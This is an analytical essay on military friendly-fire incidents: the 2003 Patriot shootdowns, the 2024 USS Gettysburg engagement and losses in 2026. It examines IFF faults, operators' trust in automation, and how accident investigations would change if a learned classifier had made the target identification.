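The radar had tracked a real aircraft, but the battery received no IFF reply. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 challenges, but it hadn't loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. If the fault had cut power to both modes, loading the codes would have made no difference. The board concluded only that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely.

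Ground crew checked the Mode 4 equipment before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for flying without IFF. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a check by radio challenge after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.

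The board was sure that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. Narrower criteria, a short delay, or a route that took account of the Patriot batteries might also have prevented it. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the engagement had no single cause.

### The F/A-18 and automatic mode

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until somebody switched a launcher to "ready", which was meant to give people time to check again. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years, led the Army laboratory's work on the accidents.

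Electromagnetic interference, either between radars or within one, caused the system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker, which guided its final approach, found no missile and locked onto the F/A-18, and the pilot died.

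On this account, the software applied the missile label to a false track, not to the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles wouldn't have helped, and even a perfect IFF reply from the jet might not have stopped the launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley considered that unfair and a case of hindsight bias. He has a good argument, since the same order would not have fired a missile in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise each engagement.

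The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot operated largely automatically, and operators had learned to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

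Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. By that measure, 99.995 percent of sorties were safe from it. But if we count the nine missiles and two aircraft together, 18 percent of its engagements killed or endangered friendly crews. Real threats were rare, as they were on the *Merrow*'s watch. The rate per sortie is only rough, because some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several.

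Hawley traces the trouble to the 1970s, when engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where air traffic was denser and harder to identify, and its software handled ambiguous cases badly. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But they needed it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for manual control. The mode's apparent success led to what Hawley calls "unwarranted trust".

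Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper, but the Army later reduced crews' training and experience. Crews practised "rote drills" instead of learning when to doubt the system. He argues that automation doesn't reduce the need for expertise, because an operator who seldom has to intervene must still recognise the rare case that requires it. After the 2003 accidents, a specialist on the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

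Hawley is describing his own foresight, so his account deserves some caution. But the British board and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system, and Hawley limits his claim. He writes that specialists can predict the kinds of errors people will make with automation, but not how many or when. A navy could use such a forecast to design drills, but not to estimate an error rate for an assurance case.

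During the war, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so in Hawley's view this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, no more missiles came. The Army later added oversight and taught crews to question the software's classifications. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when testers departed from the script.

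### USS *Gettysburg*

The *Gettysburg* was much better connected than the Patriot battery. It had Mode 5, a newer encrypted form of IFF, and Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. It also directed air and missile defence for the *Harry S. Truman* carrier strike group. On 21 December 2024 the group carried out its first strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen, then spent hours defending itself against drones and missiles.

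The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation in December 2025. The times below are in GMT and come from Air Force Times and *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer. The two accounts differ by about a minute on when the cruiser first fired.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
| 9:51 p.m. | All strike aircraft are back aboard the *Truman*, but some tankers and defensive patrols are still flying |
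| 11:23 p.m. | The *Gettysburg* detects two approaching tracks |
| 11:24 to 11:26 p.m. | The cruiser fires two SM-2 missiles, about 40 seconds apart |
| 11:25 p.m. | An officer on the strike group's staff notices friendly symbols where the cruiser had reported a missile |
| The next few minutes | Someone calls over the radio, "Stop shooting at us" |

Both tracks were F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The lead jet's crew ejected and survived. The missile fired at the second jet passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire at it.

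For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the strike group's battle watch captain didn't order the cruiser to hold or cease fire. The group worked by "command by negation", under which a subordinate may act unless a superior objects, so silence allowed the cruiser to continue. But only an order that arrived within about 40 seconds of the first launch could have prevented the second. A later order could only have made the crew abandon a missile in flight or protected the third jet. The delay was a serious failure of supervision, but it doesn't explain why the cruiser opened fire.

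The captain and his team had a minute or two to decide. People aboard the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The *Gettysburg* hadn't taken part in planning the strikes, and its crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, without the plan for defensive patrols. The officer who controlled the fighters was aboard the *Truman*. Yet the investigation found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly, according to The Washington Times (2025). The lead jet, for instance, had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers and was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots.

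The cruiser's screens showed the jets as "unknown". That is a reasonable label when identification fails, but after hours of attacks the crew took them for anti-ship missiles. The *Merrow*'s officers could make the same mistake when a classifier correctly declines to name an emitter.

Link 16's three-hour outage ended more than two hours before the shots, so it doesn't by itself explain the label. But the network had performed poorly for weeks, and the investigation also listed a problem with the position reports that aircraft send over it. The IFF equipment was worse. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes findings that the equipment sometimes displayed old data, failed to show Mode 5 replies or failed to match them with tracks shared by other ships and aircraft.

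The watch officer's logbook recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day in the week before the accident. In the last five hours the equipment failed and needed resetting five times, and nobody reported this to the strike group. The watch that had just taken over didn't know the IFF was faulty. The radar picture was also incomplete, because the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft had a fault.

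How much a missing IFF reply should worry an officer depends on how often the equipment fails:

odds of a missile after no reply = odds before × P(no reply from a missile) / P(no reply from a friendly aircraft)

A missile never replies to IFF, so the probability of a missing reply from a missile is 1. Suppose one missile approaches for every 20 friendly aircraft. If IFF fails for 1 friendly aircraft in 100, a missing reply raises the odds of a missile from 1 to 20 to 5 to 1, a probability of 83 percent. If IFF fails for half of them, the odds rise only to 1 to 10, or 9 percent. An officer who wrongly believes the equipment works will therefore be far too confident that an aircraft that doesn't reply is a missile. Air Force Times reports that investigators attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

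### What the Navy emphasised

The Navy's summary focuses mostly on people and training. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of integrated training, weak cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning the crew didn't do enough to challenge or correct a mistaken decision. The cruiser had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise together to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

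Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Navy had relieved the captain in January 2025. The fleet commander accepted some blame, writing that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its lack of practice.

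There is a good case for the Navy's emphasis. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too. More than 30 ships had fought in the region, yet only the *Gettysburg* is known to have shot down an American fighter. But the summary doesn't mention equipment, and a working IFF would have identified the jets. A crew can't allow for a fault that nobody has told them about. The Navy addressed both problems, with 15 training initiatives and more than $55 million to correct faults in the Aegis combat system. Outsiders can't fully judge how much each problem contributed, because the Navy redacted this report more heavily than the other three it released that day.

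### The cases compared

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was opaque at the time | The Patriot crew couldn't tell why there was no IFF reply, and the Tornado's crew didn't know their IFF had failed | The battalion couldn't tell that the missile track was false | The new watch didn't know that the IFF was faulty |
| What was knowable beforehand | The missile criteria were too broad for Iraq, and Mode 4 had done badly in exercises | In automatic mode, a launcher switched to "ready" could fire at once | The logbook recorded frequent IFF faults, and the group had trained together very little |
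| What the records allowed | A detailed public account, though the cause of the IFF fault remained only probable | An explanation of the false track, but a less complete public account | A reconstruction minute by minute, with important conclusions redacted |

In each case, someone could have found an important weakness before the accident without understanding any complex software. The records were limited partly for technical reasons. The Defense Science Board wrote of the 2003 incidents that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes".

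This kind of comparison is not yet possible for a more recent loss. On 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake, and the Congressional Research Service also lists them as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*) that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible, but this is not an official finding. It was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* (2026) rules out operator error and blames air defence networks that don't share tracks, which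 goes further than the public evidence allows.

According to Central Command's preliminary assessment, an American F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that a full investigation is under way.

### If a learned model had made the identification

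Many of these faults would have mattered just as much with a learned model. The Tornado still wouldn't have answered the challenge, and an order to switch launchers to "ready" would still have fired a missile. A navy that buys a learned classifier should therefore check first that its crews know which inputs are working and what each mode allows the system to do.

The British board's finding about the missile criteria would have been much harder to reach if a learned model had classified the Tornado. Investigators could compare the aircraft's descent with a written rule and conclude that the rule was too broad. With a learned model, they would have no such rule to read, so they would have to vary the speed, height and angle of descent in software and record where the label changed. That would show how close the Tornado was to a different label, but not why the boundary was there.

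The training data might explain the misidentification. If the model had learned from examples of missiles from around the world but few of aircraft landing near Patriot batteries, its data card could show the same mistake that the board found in the criteria. Correcting it would take more work than narrowing a written rule because the navy would have to retrain and retest the model.

Missing data would need particular attention. Suppose the training recordings came from exercises in which IFF nearly always worked. Almost every track without a reply would have been hostile, and the model would learn to treat a missing reply as strong evidence of a threat. Aboard a ship with faulty IFF, it could repeatedly identify friendly jets as hostile with high confidence. A programmer can make the same mistake in a written rule, but a reviewer is more likely to notice it there. The input should at least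 distinguish "no reply" from "IFF not working", and the training data should contain examples of both.

A learned classifier that must choose from a list might also have misled the *Gettysburg*'s crew further, by replacing "unknown" with "anti-ship missile, 94 percent". But a model trained on many carrier landings might have recognised two jets approaching to land. The public evidence doesn't show which was more likely.

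Replay would make other parts of the investigation easier. Investigators can't rerun a crew's decision, because the crew now knows what the target was and may have forgotten what it knew at the time. Members of the *Truman*'s air wing, for example, couldn't recall anyone representing the cruiser's air defence team at a planning meeting. With software, an investigator can change one input at a time and keep the rest the same. For an aircraft like the Tornado, the results might look like this.

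| Change to the saved input (illustrative) | Model's probability of a missile |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| Add a valid IFF reply | 2% |
| Replace "no reply" with "IFF not working" | 55% |
| Add the next 15 seconds of the flight path | 20% |

These results would support repairing the IFF and giving crews a reason to wait. They would also show that marking the IFF as faulty wasn't enough, since the model would still rate a missile as most likely. They wouldn't show whether the crew would have held fire at 55 percent. Testing that would require drills with other crews.

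Replay isn't unique to learned models. Investigators could replay Patriot's hand-written rules too, if they had the same records.

An investigator could also run the model on recordings of flights that ended safely, to see how often it came close to the same mistake. That would give a much better basis for estimating its error rate than a single accident. But even if the model made no errors on 41,000 independent recorded sorties, the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate would be about 3 in 41,000. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in that many sorties, so replaying an entire war's flights without an error couldn't rule out an error rate as high as Patriot's.
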